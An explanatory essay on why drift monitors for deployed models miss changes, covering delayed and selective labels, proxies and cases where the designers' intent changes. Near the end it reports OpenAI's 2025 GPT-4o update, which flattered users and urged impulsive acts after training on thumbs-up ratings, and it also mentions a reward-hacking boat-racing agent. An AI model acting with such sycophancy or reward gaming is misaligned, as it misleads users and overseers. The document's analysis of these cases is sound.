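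Late labels can still make predictions much less accurate. In a separate demonstration on an Agrawal stream, in which ADWIN's alarms reset the model, accuracy was 81% with prompt labels and 66% with late ones. When changes are 20,000 cases apart and labels arrive 10,000 cases late, the model has no labels from the current concept for at least half of each period between changes. If labels were more than 20,000 cases late, every alarm would come after the next change.

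One detector found all four changes on every stream in both experiments, but only because it raised so many alarms that some were bound to follow each real change. It applied the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether one group of numbers tends to be higher than another, to windows of just ten cases. With late labels, it raised a median of more than 1,500 alarms on each stream. On Waveform, where ADWIN and DDM typically found nothing, the detectors that found all four changes raised between 8 and 2,473 alarms.

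The paper's other figures need careful reading. For the streams with missing labels, it reports roughly a hundred alarms for each change found. Labels were about a hundred cases apart on these streams, so the software probably counted the same alarm again at every case until the next label arrived. The average delays also seem to include false alarms. SeqDrift2, another detector that compares windows, has an average delay of 5,100 cases on MIXED, although no label from after a change could arrive until 10,000 cases later. It raised eight alarms for the four changes, and dividing the total delay by eight instead of four would explain the figure. The Wilcoxon detector's average delay of 0.04 cases is meaningless for the same reason.

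### When the model decides which labels exist

Labels are selective when the model's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A lender sees whether accepted applicants repay, but not whether refused applicants would have repaid. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem in fields such as criminal justice, where the data for evaluating a new system come from decisions made under the old one.

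Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and its model accepts 7,000. The model refuses all self-employed applicants because many of them used to default. Then self-employed people begin to earn more steadily, and far more of the refused applicants would now repay.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Accepted applicants who default | 350 | 350 |
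| Refused applicants | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 900 | 1,800 |
| Measured error rate (accepted only) | 5% | 5% |
| True error rate (all applicants) | 12.5% | 21.5% |

The true error rate has risen by nine percentage points, but the measured rate hasn't changed. Waiting longer wouldn't help, because the lender's records contain every application, every decision and the outcomes of the accepted loans, and the distribution of these data is the same as before. As with input monitors, any test on these records is therefore no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had changed.

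Selective labels can also make a model look better than it is. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated a lender that trains and evaluates its model only on people it has already accepted. In this evaluation, about 1.4% of the loans the model approved would go bad, compared with about 21% when it was evaluated on a representative group of applicants. The first figure was so low because the model was choosing the safest people from a group that earlier models had already filtered. On real data from an online lender, the typical error in this estimate was much smaller, about 3.6 percentage points.

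Some organisations fill the gap with the model's own predictions, which is worse. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) studied applications for bank accounts, where a bank can't confirm that a blocked application was fraudulent. Banks commonly record such applications as fraud and train the next model on them. Pombal and colleagues simulated four rounds of this with data from more than 500,000 applications. In each round they set the model to flag 5% of the applicants recorded as legitimate. The share of all legitimate applicants it flagged was much higher and kept rising, and for older applicants it went from 8% to 30%. Each wrongly flagged application was used as an example of fraud to train the next model and counted as a correct prediction in the monitoring data. Discarding old training data narrowed the gap between the recorded and real rates, but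 it widened the difference between age groups.

The comment filter avoids this problem because its reviewers check comments at random. If they checked only the comments the filter flagged, they would never find the harassment it missed.

### Choosing which cases to label

When labels are expensive, the owners can try to spend their labelling budget on the most informative cases. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called CDSeer, developed partly at the telecommunications company Ericsson. CDSeer groups the latest 1,000 cases into clusters of similar cases, and experts label one case from each cluster. An algorithm then spreads the 15 most recent expert labels to the other cases in the window, based on similarity. A second model, the inspector, is trained on all these labels. CDSeer counts an error whenever the inspector's prediction differs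 from the deployed model's, and monitors these errors with a Page–Hinkley test. Unlike the student in STUDD, the inspector learns from new labels, so it can respond to real drift even if the inputs stay the same.

On the six main data sets, CDSeer needed labels for only 0.6% to 0.8% of cases. In Ericsson's router data, where equipment upgrades had caused two changes, it found both in every run, and 71% of its alarms were correct. ECHO, an earlier method that asks for labels when its model is uncertain, also found both changes, but only 14% of its alarms were correct and it needed labels for 48% of the cases. CDSeer did much worse on records of computing jobs at Google, where it found 36% of the changes and only 18% of its alarms were correct. Nobody knows when the Google data changed, so Pham and colleagues ran a Page–Hinkley test with all the labels and treated its alarms as the correct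 answers. The low scores therefore show disagreement with another detector, which may have been wrong.

CDSeer assumes that cases in the same cluster usually have the same label. That assumption could fail for the comment filter if two comments used nearly the same words but only one was harassment. Small changes are also easy to miss with so few labels. If a new rule affects 1% of comments, a random sample of 15 has only a 14% chance of including an affected one. Clustering would help if the affected comments formed their own cluster, but not if they were scattered among ordinary ones.

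Choosing which cases to review also distorts the error rate unless the owners correct for it. Suppose the filter flags 300 of the day's 10,000 comments, and reviewers check 50 flagged comments and 50 others. They find ten mistakes in the first group and five in the second. The raw error rate is 15%, but flagged comments are only 3% of the total. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 10% = 10.3%. This correction works only if every kind of comment has some chance of being selected, because weighting can't correct for a group that reviewers never check.

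### Checking refused cases

The direct remedy for selective labels is to accept, at random, a few cases that would otherwise be refused. If the lender in the example gave loans to 60 of its 3,000 refused applicants each month, about 18 would repay before the change and 36 after it. The standard deviation of the monthly count is about 3.5, so the lender could detect the change from a single month's loans once their outcomes were known. But if the share who repay rose only from 30% to 35%, the lender would need about a year of such loans before the difference reached three standard deviations.

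These checks are expensive for the lender. Before the change, 42 of the 60 extra borrowers would default each month, adding 12% to its 350 defaults. In some fields such checks are unacceptable. For example, a court can't release dangerous defendants at random to see what they do. Even in lending, data on randomly approved loans are rare. Kozodoi and colleagues had such a sample and report that only one earlier series of studies had anything similar.

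A cheaper option is to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine ways of correcting a model's training for the missing outcomes, and only four ranked better than ignoring refused applicants. The best reduced the share of bad loans among those approved from 23.9% to 22.1%. Estimated outcomes were more useful for evaluation, where they cut the typical error in predicting that share from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. But they are little help in detecting drift among refused applicants, because an estimate based on past borrowers would keep predicting that self-employed applicants will default, however much their incomes had improved.

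### Proxy outcomes

When the real outcome takes too long, organisations can monitor something that arrives sooner. In healthcare, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), these substitutes include billing codes, laboratory results and earlier outcomes, such as a patient's return to hospital within 30 days in place of outcomes after 90 days. The shorter measure saves two months, but it is a different label, and its relation to the real outcome can change. (Even prompt and complete labels of the real outcome can express an old intention, which faster feedback wouldn't fix.)

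Suppose a model predicts which patients will return within 90 days, and the hospital judges it by returns within 30. The hospital then starts phoning patients every week during their first month at home, and some who would have returned in the third week now return in the sixth. The model's 90-day predictions are as good as before, but more of them count as errors, so the monitor may raise a false alarm. Conversely, if patients begin to fall ill in the second month for a new reason, the 30-day figures will stay the same while the model misses more and more of the patients who return.

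The hospital can limit this risk by continuing to record 90-day outcomes and regularly checking how well the 30-day outcomes predict them. The proxy then gives an early warning, which the 90-day outcomes confirm or correct two months later. A lender can't make this check for applicants it would otherwise refuse unless it lends to some of them.

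## Why a change in what designers want can leave the data unchanged

Suppose a website has solved all these problems, so that reviewers promptly label a large random sample of comments and apply the handbook without mistakes. If the owners then start to want something different from what the handbook prescribes, a short proof shows that any detector, whether described above or invented in future, may miss the change.

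### The argument

Let the record R be everything the monitoring system stores over some period. For the comment filter, R contains the comments, the filter's verdicts and confidence scores, the reviewers' labels and any ratings from users. A detector takes R and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Some detectors also use random numbers, so let φ(R) be the probability of an alarm given R.

Now compare two situations. In one, the owners want what they have always wanted. In the other, they have changed their minds about some comments, which is a change of target. If R has the distribution P₀ in the first situation and P₁ in the second, then

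false alarm rate = average of φ(R) under P₀

power = average of φ(R) under P₁

If P₀ and P₁ are the same distribution, the power and the false alarm rate are averages of the same function over the same distribution, so they are equal.

The limit on input monitors also applies when the record includes the labels. It holds for any number of cases, independent or not, and for any φ, even if the detector is a very capable language model that reads every comment. Such a model might conclude, perhaps correctly, that the handbook is too lenient, but it would reach that conclusion just as often if the owners were still happy with the handbook.

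Often the two distributions will differ a little. The usual measure of the difference is the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same record. An alarm is itself an event, so

power − false alarm rate ≤ TV(P₀, P₁)

This inequality is standard in statistics. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies it to software that tries to tell students' essays from AI-written ones. If the TV distance between one student's writing and the AI's is at most 0.05, and the university accepts at most a 1% chance of falsely accusing that student, the software can catch no more than 6% of the AI-written essays. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) states the same limit as an error rate. If both situations are equally likely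 beforehand, even an ideal detector is wrong with probability ½ × (1 − TV), which is no better than a coin toss when TV is zero. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives a related limit and constructs a case in which a detector reaches it, so no tighter limit holds in general.

### A new view of pile-ons

Suppose the owners of the comment filter decide that coordinated pile-ons are harassment, even when each comment is mild. Such comments make up 3% of the total, and the reviewers keep labelling them "acceptable" because their handbook hasn't changed.

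Facebook made a similar decision in 2021, when it announced that it would remove coordinated mass harassment of people at heightened risk of offline harm, such as dissidents, even if no single item broke its rules (Davis, 2021, *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment*). The owners of the comment filter have made their decision but have not yet announced it.

The comments, the verdicts and the labels all have the same distribution as before, and the filter still disagrees with the reviewers on 10% of comments. To find how often it departs from what the owners want, let d be the share of comments on which the owners now disagree with the handbook, and let a be the fraction of those on which the filter also disagrees with it. Then

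error against the intention = measured error + d × (1 − 2a)

On the disputed comments, every filter decision that was right by the handbook is now wrong, and vice versa. If the filter lets every pile-on comment through, a is 0 and the error measured against the designers' intention is 13%. If it already flags them all, a is 1 and the error is 7%.

Published statistics can have the same gap. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* estimates how common bullying and harassment are on the company's platforms, but the estimate covers only cases that reviewers can judge without a deeper understanding of context. Reviewers need that context to tell whether a mild comment is part of a pile-on, so a new rule about pile-ons might not change the estimate.

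The argument holds even if pile-ons are visible in the data. An input monitor that uses the time and recipient of each comment might well detect a surge of them, and the surge might be what changed the owners' minds. The alarm would then be a good reason to ask the owners what they want. But the monitor would have raised the same alarm if the owners had looked at the surge and decided to keep the old rule.

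### When a few reviews follow the new rule

Perhaps some reviewers hear about the decision, and one review in 1,000 follows the new rule. The new rule changes a label only when the comment belongs to a pile-on, as 3% of comments do. The probability that a given review's label changes is therefore 0.001 × 0.03 = 0.00003, which is the total variation distance for a single review.

The distance for a series of independent reviews is at most the sum of the distances for the individual reviews. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) starts from this bound and derives sharper results. At 100 reviews a day, 100 days give 10,000 reviews and a distance of at most 0.3. A detector with a 5% chance of a false alarm over those 100 days therefore has at most a 35% chance of detecting the change.

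Counting labels gives a similar answer. The expected number of changed labels in 10,000 reviews is 0.3, and the chance that no label changes, which leaves the record exactly as it would have been otherwise, is 0.99997^10,000, or 74%.

Even the 35% bound is generous, because it allows for a detector built to look for this specific change. If no reviewer had ever labelled this kind of pile-on comment as harassment, a detector that raised an alarm at the first such label would have a 26% chance of doing so within the 100 days. A detector that tracks only the overall error rate has to pick up 0.3 extra disagreements among about 1,000, a count that varies by about 30 through chance alone. With a 5% false alarm rate, its power is 5.1%.

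More data would eventually help. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that even two very similar sources become distinguishable with enough independent samples. For the comment filter, a detector that looks for a telltale label would need 100,000 reviews, almost three years' work, for a 95% chance of finding one. The error rate would differ from its old value by three standard deviations only after about 900 million reviews, which would take nearly 25,000 years. If no reviewer follows the new rule, the distance stays at zero however long the owners wait.

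### When the recorded labels do change

Suppose instead that the labels do change, and reviewers go from labeling 24% of comments that contain a certain phrase as harassment to labeling 32%. With enough reviews, a detector will detect the increase, but it has at least three possible explanations. The table assumes that reviewers sometimes miss harassment but never label an acceptable comment as harassment.

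| What changed | Comments that are harassment under the rule in use | Share of these that reviewers catch | Recorded as harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world: more users mean the phrase as an insult | 30% → 40% | 80% | 24% → 32% |
| The reviewers' care | 40% | 60% → 80% | 24% → 32% |
| The rule: a new handbook covers more uses | 30% → 40% | 80% | 24% → 32% |

The owners need to know which explanation is right before they reuse old labels as training data. If the world changed, the old labels were right when the reviewers gave them. If the reviewers became more careful, many of the old "acceptable" labels were always mistakes. If the rule changed, the owners should have the old comments relabelled under the new rule.

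Researchers who study mislabelled training data face part of this problem. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that different combinations of true labels and labelling errors can produce the same recorded labels. According to *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023), researchers usually handle this by adding assumptions, for instance that some examples certainly have correct labels, or by collecting several labels for each example. Having several reviewers label each comment would help the owners measure how careful the reviewers are, because careless people tend to make different mistakes. But the extra labels wouldn't show whether the handbook still matches what the owners want, since all the reviewers follow the same handbook.

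Reviewers' care varies, even within a single sitting. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from people who each labelled 200 small pictures in a row. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but one person was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got sharply worse. Another improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The paper selected these two because their accuracy changed so clearly, so they aren't typical. It could measure the changes because the pictures, unlike borderline comments, have known answers.

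Crime statistics show how hard a jump can be to interpret. The police in England and Wales record offences, while a separate survey asks people whether they have been victims of crime. For comparable types of crime, the Office for National Statistics found that both series fell between 2003 and 2014. Police figures then rose until 2019, while the survey's estimates generally kept falling. The statisticians attribute the rise to better police recording, which affected violent crime figures most. The Office for Statistics Regulation says the return of regular outside audits in 2014 was a key reason for the improvement.

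Several causes can also act together. BBC News' *Violent crime figures show 'small but genuine increase'* reports that a government statistician attributed one year's rise in recorded violence to changes in recording and categorising, more victims coming forward, and some real increase. Police records of sexual offences rose by 14% that year, but a survey found no significant change in the share of adults who had been victims of sexual assault. Someone with only the police records could not have separated these causes. The survey helped because its figures don't depend on how carefully the police record crimes.

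### Retraining towards an old target

A system that retrains itself on recorded labels can move further from what its owners want while its measured performance improves. Suppose the filter at first flags a third of the pile-on comments, perhaps because their tone is slightly hostile. Under the handbook, these flags are mistakes, so the next round of training teaches the filter to let such comments through. The figures below assume that nothing else changes.

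| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on other comments | 9% | 9% |
| Pile-on comments flagged | 1% | 0% |
| Pile-on comments let through | 2% | 3% |
| Measured error | 10% | 9% |
| Error against the intention | 11% | 12% |

Retraining isn't always harmful in this situation. If it also cut the errors on other comments from 9% to 7%, the error against the intention would fall to 10%. But the owners can't tell from the measured error whether retraining helped or hurt, because it falls in both cases.

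Testing the new model before its release doesn't solve the problem either. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* proposes first trying every retrained model on part of the live traffic, in a canary test, and returning to the old model if the new one does worse. The paper mainly addresses the risk of retraining on corrupted input data. In its own test with corrupted data, the system did return to old models, but it still scored lower than simpler policies that just retrained. The canary test compares models using recorded labels, so for the comment filter, it would favour the version that follows the old handbook more closely.

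### Don't designers know when they change their minds?

One could object that this isn't a real problem, because people don't need a statistical test to know what they have decided, and the filter's owners could rewrite the handbook the day they change their minds.

That is right for a declared decision by a small team, but even a deliberate decision can take a long time. When Facebook's staff discussed mass harassment in June 2021, four months before the company announced its new policy, they had already held 12 working groups and 97 meetings or other exchanges with outsiders, according to Facebook's *Brigading & Mass Harassment* (2021). The document also acknowledges that there was no broadly accepted way to detect or measure such attacks. Some of the people involved presumably wanted a different rule well before reviewers had one to apply.

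In a large organisation, the people who know about a change may also work in different departments from those who watch the monitors. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024) write in *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* that the engineers on call often did little or nothing to develop the models they look after. Knowledge of events that could make a model outdated is spread across marketing, product development and other departments, and some of it is lost when staff leave.

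An organisation can even lose a decision that it wrote down. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Facebook's decisions about content, describes such a case in *Öcalan's isolation*. In 2017 Facebook wrote internal guidance that let users discuss the prison conditions of people it had designated as dangerous. This was partly because of concern about Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party who is in prison in Turkey. Facebook failed to transfer the guidance when it moved to a new review system in 2018, and nobody noticed for about three years.

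In early 2021, Facebook's software flagged an Instagram post about Öcalan's solitary confinement. One moderator removed the post, and a second agreed that it broke the rules. A monitor that compared the software with the moderators, or the moderators with each other, would have counted this as a success. The company found the missing guidance only after the Board took up the user's appeal. Facebook said it couldn't determine how many other posts it had removed while the guidance was missing. The Board recommended that, where necessary, the company exclude the resulting mistakes from its classifiers' training data.

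People also form some wishes only when they see a system's outputs. An owner who has never thought about pile-ons has no decision about them to announce until they see one that the filter let through.

### Complaints, overrides and the meaning of real drift

The organisation also learns of a change in other ways. Users complain, moderators override the filter, and managers ask why a certain comment is still online. These messages belong in the record. If complaints about pile-ons jumped from 20 a day to 40, a simple count would reveal the change within a day or two. The inequality still applies to the larger record, but it hardly limits a detector if the distance between the two distributions is now close to 1, as it may be.

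How much this helps depends on whose wishes the messages express. Complaints come from users, who may be unhappy for years before the owners agree with them, or may never notice something the owners have come to dislike. An owner's override is better evidence, if somebody records it. The organisation may also judge complaints by the outdated rule. In the Öcalan case, the second moderator upheld the removal without access to the missing guidance. If reviewers of the comment filter reject every complaint about a pile-on because the handbook allows each individual comment, a monitor that counts only successful complaints will show no change.

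A third reply is that drift research already calls this real drift. Whether this is correct depends on what Y means. If Y means the recorded label, there is no real drift, because the reviewers call pile-on comments "acceptable" both before and after the owners' decision, and a detector that raises no alarm is working correctly. If Y means the intended label, the decision does cause real drift, but the detector has no data on Y. Either definition is fine, but a detector designed for one kind of label can't be expected to find changes in the other.

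This limit also differs from the one that Hinder and colleagues prove, which a detector can often overcome by assuming something about how labels vary between similar inputs. Such an assumption doesn't help with the pile-ons, because even unlimited data about every comment would be the same whether or not the designers' aims had changed.

### Corrupted rewards and hidden preferences

The closest formal result comes from research on agents that learn from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves between states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward, which may be wrong. In one example, a program that learned to play a boat-racing game collected points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, and it lost every race.

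The proof by Everitt and colleagues compares each possible world with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the errors change so that the observed rewards stay the same. A state with an observed reward of 0.9 might have a true reward of 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other. The agent's history is the same in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. They conclude that if there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted, any agent's worst-case regret, the shortfall compared with an agent given the true rewards, is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

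Like the reward theorem, the argument about the comment filter relies on two situations that produce the same data, but its assumptions are different. In the reward problem, the true rewards are unknown but fixed, whereas the filter's target can change over time. The agent has to choose actions and do well in the worst case, while a detector only has to report whether something has changed. The reward theorem also needs a large class of possible worlds that includes every kind of corruption, but the argument about the filter needs only one pair of situations with the same data.

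Everitt and colleagues also describe conditions under which an agent can learn the true rewards. One is that the agent can observe each state's reward from somewhere that is certainly free of corruption. Another is that it has enough separate observations of each reward that the correct ones must outnumber the wrong ones. A majority vote among reviewers wouldn't meet the second condition, because an outdated handbook affects all of them in the same way. To meet the first, the owners would need some labels they know match their current wishes.

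Inferring what designers want from their behaviour is difficult, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows. The paper treats behaviour as the product of what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. Many combinations of the two lead to the same behaviour, including one in which people want the exact opposite of what they seem to want and are consistently bad at getting it. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule that combination out, because it is about as simple as the sensible one.

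The ambiguity is more ordinary for the comment filter. If the owners don't change the handbook during a month of pile-ons, they may approve of it, or they may want to change it but be too busy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing between such explanations requires assumptions about what people want or how they plan, and that observation alone can't supply those assumptions. A reasonable assumption here is that an owner who has read a comment carefully and says it should be flagged does want it flagged. But this assumption is useful only if somebody shows the owner the comment and asks.

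## Cases in which the recorded label and the intention came apart

The comment filter is an invented example, but recorded labels have also failed to match the intention in real systems. Sometimes the intended target changes and the labels are updated late or not at all, and sometimes the label never matched the intention because it measured something easier to record. Drift detectors compare the present with the past, so even a perfect one would miss a label that was wrong from the start.

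### A new definition of high blood pressure

In November 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the blood pressure at which adults count as having hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. Muntner and colleagues applied both definitions to the same 2011 to 2014 survey of US adults and found that 31.9% had hypertension under the old definition and 45.6% under the new one.

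Researchers elsewhere found similar jumps. *Prevalence, awareness, treatment, and control of hypertension* covers 163,770 Iranians aged 35 to 70, *Insight into blood pressure targets for universal coverage of hypertension services* covers 27,165 Iranians aged 25 and over, and *Blood Pressure Control and Cardiovascular Outcomes* covers adults in South Korea. (The last two compare the new definition with a slightly different older guideline.)

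| Adults with hypertension | Older definition | 2017 definition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.9% | 45.6% |
| Iran, ages 35 to 70 | 22.3% | 36.5% |
| Iran, ages 25 and over | 29.9% | 53.7% |
| South Korea | 30.4% | 49.2% |

By a rough calculation, the new definition could nearly double the error rate of a model trained on older diagnoses. Suppose a US clinic uses age, weight and laboratory results to predict who has hypertension, so that staff can invite those people for a check. Out of 10,000 adults, 3,190 have hypertension by the old definition. If the model finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, it makes 1,319 mistakes, an error rate of 13%. The new definition adds 1,370 people. If the model flags only 10% of them, its error rate rises to 24%, and it finds just 59% of the people with hypertension.

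A model that had learned to associate hypertension with age and poor health could easily miss most of the added people, because they differ from earlier patients. In the larger Iranian study, they were mainly young, literate men with few risk factors. In the other study, the biggest increase was among people aged 25 to 34, from 7.3% to 30.7%.

The clinic's recorded error rate depends on where the labels come from. If staff calculate them from blood-pressure readings and all adopt the new limits on the same day, the rate jumps from 13% to 24%. After a long stable period, ADWIN would need about 300 labelled cases to detect the jump. If the labels are doctors' diagnoses and doctors adopt the guideline one by one, the rate rises gradually and the alarm comes later. If the labels come from software that still applies the old limits, the recorded rate stays at 13%.

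The size of the change also depends on what the model is for. According to Muntner and colleagues, the share of US adults for whom the guidelines recommended medication rose only from 34.3% to 36.2%, so a model that selects people for drug treatment would need a much smaller correction than one that predicts the diagnosis. The share of treated patients whose blood pressure was above the recommended goal rose more, from 39.0% to 53.4%. A hospital that tracked this figure without knowing about the guideline might conclude that its treatment had suddenly got worse.

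Two medical associations had announced this change, so nobody needed a detector to discover it. If the clinic had kept the blood-pressure readings, it could apply the new limits to them and repair its training data fairly easily. If it had stored only "hypertension" or "no hypertension", it couldn't tell which of the old negatives had become positive.

### Standards that form during grading

People can also change a standard without announcing or even planning it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners who had built products on language models. Their task was to write automatic checks for a model that picked out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets.

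A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, which the participants could edit. It then generated several checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as instructions to another language model. While EvalGen generated the checks, the participants graded outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen kept the checks that best matched these grades and reported how well the checks and grades agreed. Each participant had up to 40 minutes.

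Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to accept those in which most entities were proper nouns. Another participant had to work out whether "Nike" was acceptable if the tweet had mentioned it only as a hashtag. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading.

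In EvalGen, the intended label is the grade a participant would give on reflection, and the recorded label is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. EvalGen could not detect this, so it would have favoured checks that rejected those outputs.

Even when a person grades honestly, the grades can leave it unclear which rule they now want. Suppose a participant grades 20 outputs, six of which contain two proper nouns and one other entity. The participant rejects three of the six under the old rule, then changes the rule and accepts the other three. A check that perfectly applies either the old rule or the new one would agree with 17 of the 20 grades (85%).

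The participants noticed the problem themselves, and several went back to change earlier grades. Such corrections are much harder in a deployed system, where thousands of old grades may already be in the training data and the people who gave them may have left.

It is debatable whether these people changed their minds or formed a view for the first time. The difference hardly matters to the owner of a drift monitor, because the early grades don't reflect the later view in either case.

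It is also unclear whether people's criteria eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they read more students' work. The argument is plausible, but a study of nine people working for less than an hour can't show what would happen after a month of grading. After a thousand outputs, a participant might rarely see a new kind.

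### New standards and inconsistent ratings

A later, longer study shows how hard it is to tell whether a rater has adopted a new standard or is just inconsistent. For *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, a researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times, but the researchers didn't know it would be repeated.

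The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the rise could easily be chance. Individual ratings moved much more, in both directions. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating has to change by about 4.4 points to be clear evidence that their view changed. The importance researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change significantly.

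Zhang and colleagues also used the first ratings to tune an AI evaluator, which then selected the ideas for the second occasion. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the unchanged idea had gained even more, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement disappeared after accounting for drift in the researchers' standards.

The data support a weaker conclusion. After the correction, the difference was −0.16 points, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes both no improvement and the full 0.29. Ratings that swing widely around a fixed standard could also produce these results, although the paper's title says that judgment drifts. An owner would treat the two explanations differently, because averaging more ratings reduces the effect of random swings but doesn't help if everyone's standard has moved.

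### Health-care costs in place of need

In the cases so far, the labels matched somebody's intention at the time, but in this example from US health systems they never did. Many of these systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex health needs for extra help. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The health systems wanted to find the sickest patients, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

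Healthcare costs are a convenient proxy for illness because every insurer and hospital already records them, and sicker people tend to have higher costs. But in the US, unequal access to care means that less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same cost-based risk score, and had more signs of uncontrolled illness.

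Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees specialists regularly, and their care costs $12,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments, and their care costs $7,000. A model that predicts both figures exactly has made no errors by its recorded labels, yet it ranks the first patient well above the second. Obermeyer and colleagues note that, by some measures of accuracy, cost looked like a good proxy for health.

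To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until patients at the margin were equally healthy, according to NIHCM, a US health-care foundation. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A drift detector wouldn't have found this problem, because the problem didn't depend on anything changing. Retraining on more recent costs would have reproduced it. The researchers found it by comparing the risk scores with patients' actual illnesses, separately for Black and White patients. Anyone with the same medical records could have made that comparison, but an error monitor that tracked only costs would never have prompted it.

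Such a monitor could even raise an alarm when its label, cost, became a better measure of need. If Black patients gained better access to care, their costs would rise to reflect their illnesses more closely. The old model would then underestimate those costs, and its recorded errors would increase.

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported in 2019 that Obermeyer's team was working with the algorithm's developer to fix the problem. The team also tested algorithms with other prediction targets and judged them by how much they reduced excess chronic illness among Black patients at a given score. Changing what the model predicts is a more direct solution than building a better detector.

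### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Ratings from users are quick and cheap to collect, but they record whether someone liked an answer, which isn't always what the designers care about. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

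The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company changed the training. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score possible answers and steer the model towards those with high scores. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

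For example, suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 8. The candid answer wins if only the main signal counts, but the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5 if ratings count for half the total. With these same scores, the flattering answer wins whenever ratings make up more than 40% of the total.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly gave good results. Its standard evaluations looked fine, and people seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small number of users. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had just been trained to get better ones. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

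Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI says some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

Monitoring after the release caught the problem. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

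It isn't clear how much of this success was due to statistics, because OpenAI doesn't say which signals were decisive or whether any automatic alarm went off. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanks everyone who spoke up. Written complaints can describe a problem that doesn't show in a thumbs-up count. It also helped that the change was sudden and noticeable, that it reached a very large number of users, and that OpenAI could return to an earlier version. The same flattery would have been harder to notice if it had crept in over ten small updates, because each version would have looked much like the last.

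According to the first account, the problem came from too much emphasis on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether people rate a conversation differently once they have acted on it. Eight people installed a browser extension that prompted them to rate their chatbot conversations straight away and again after a related event, such as receiving a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel.

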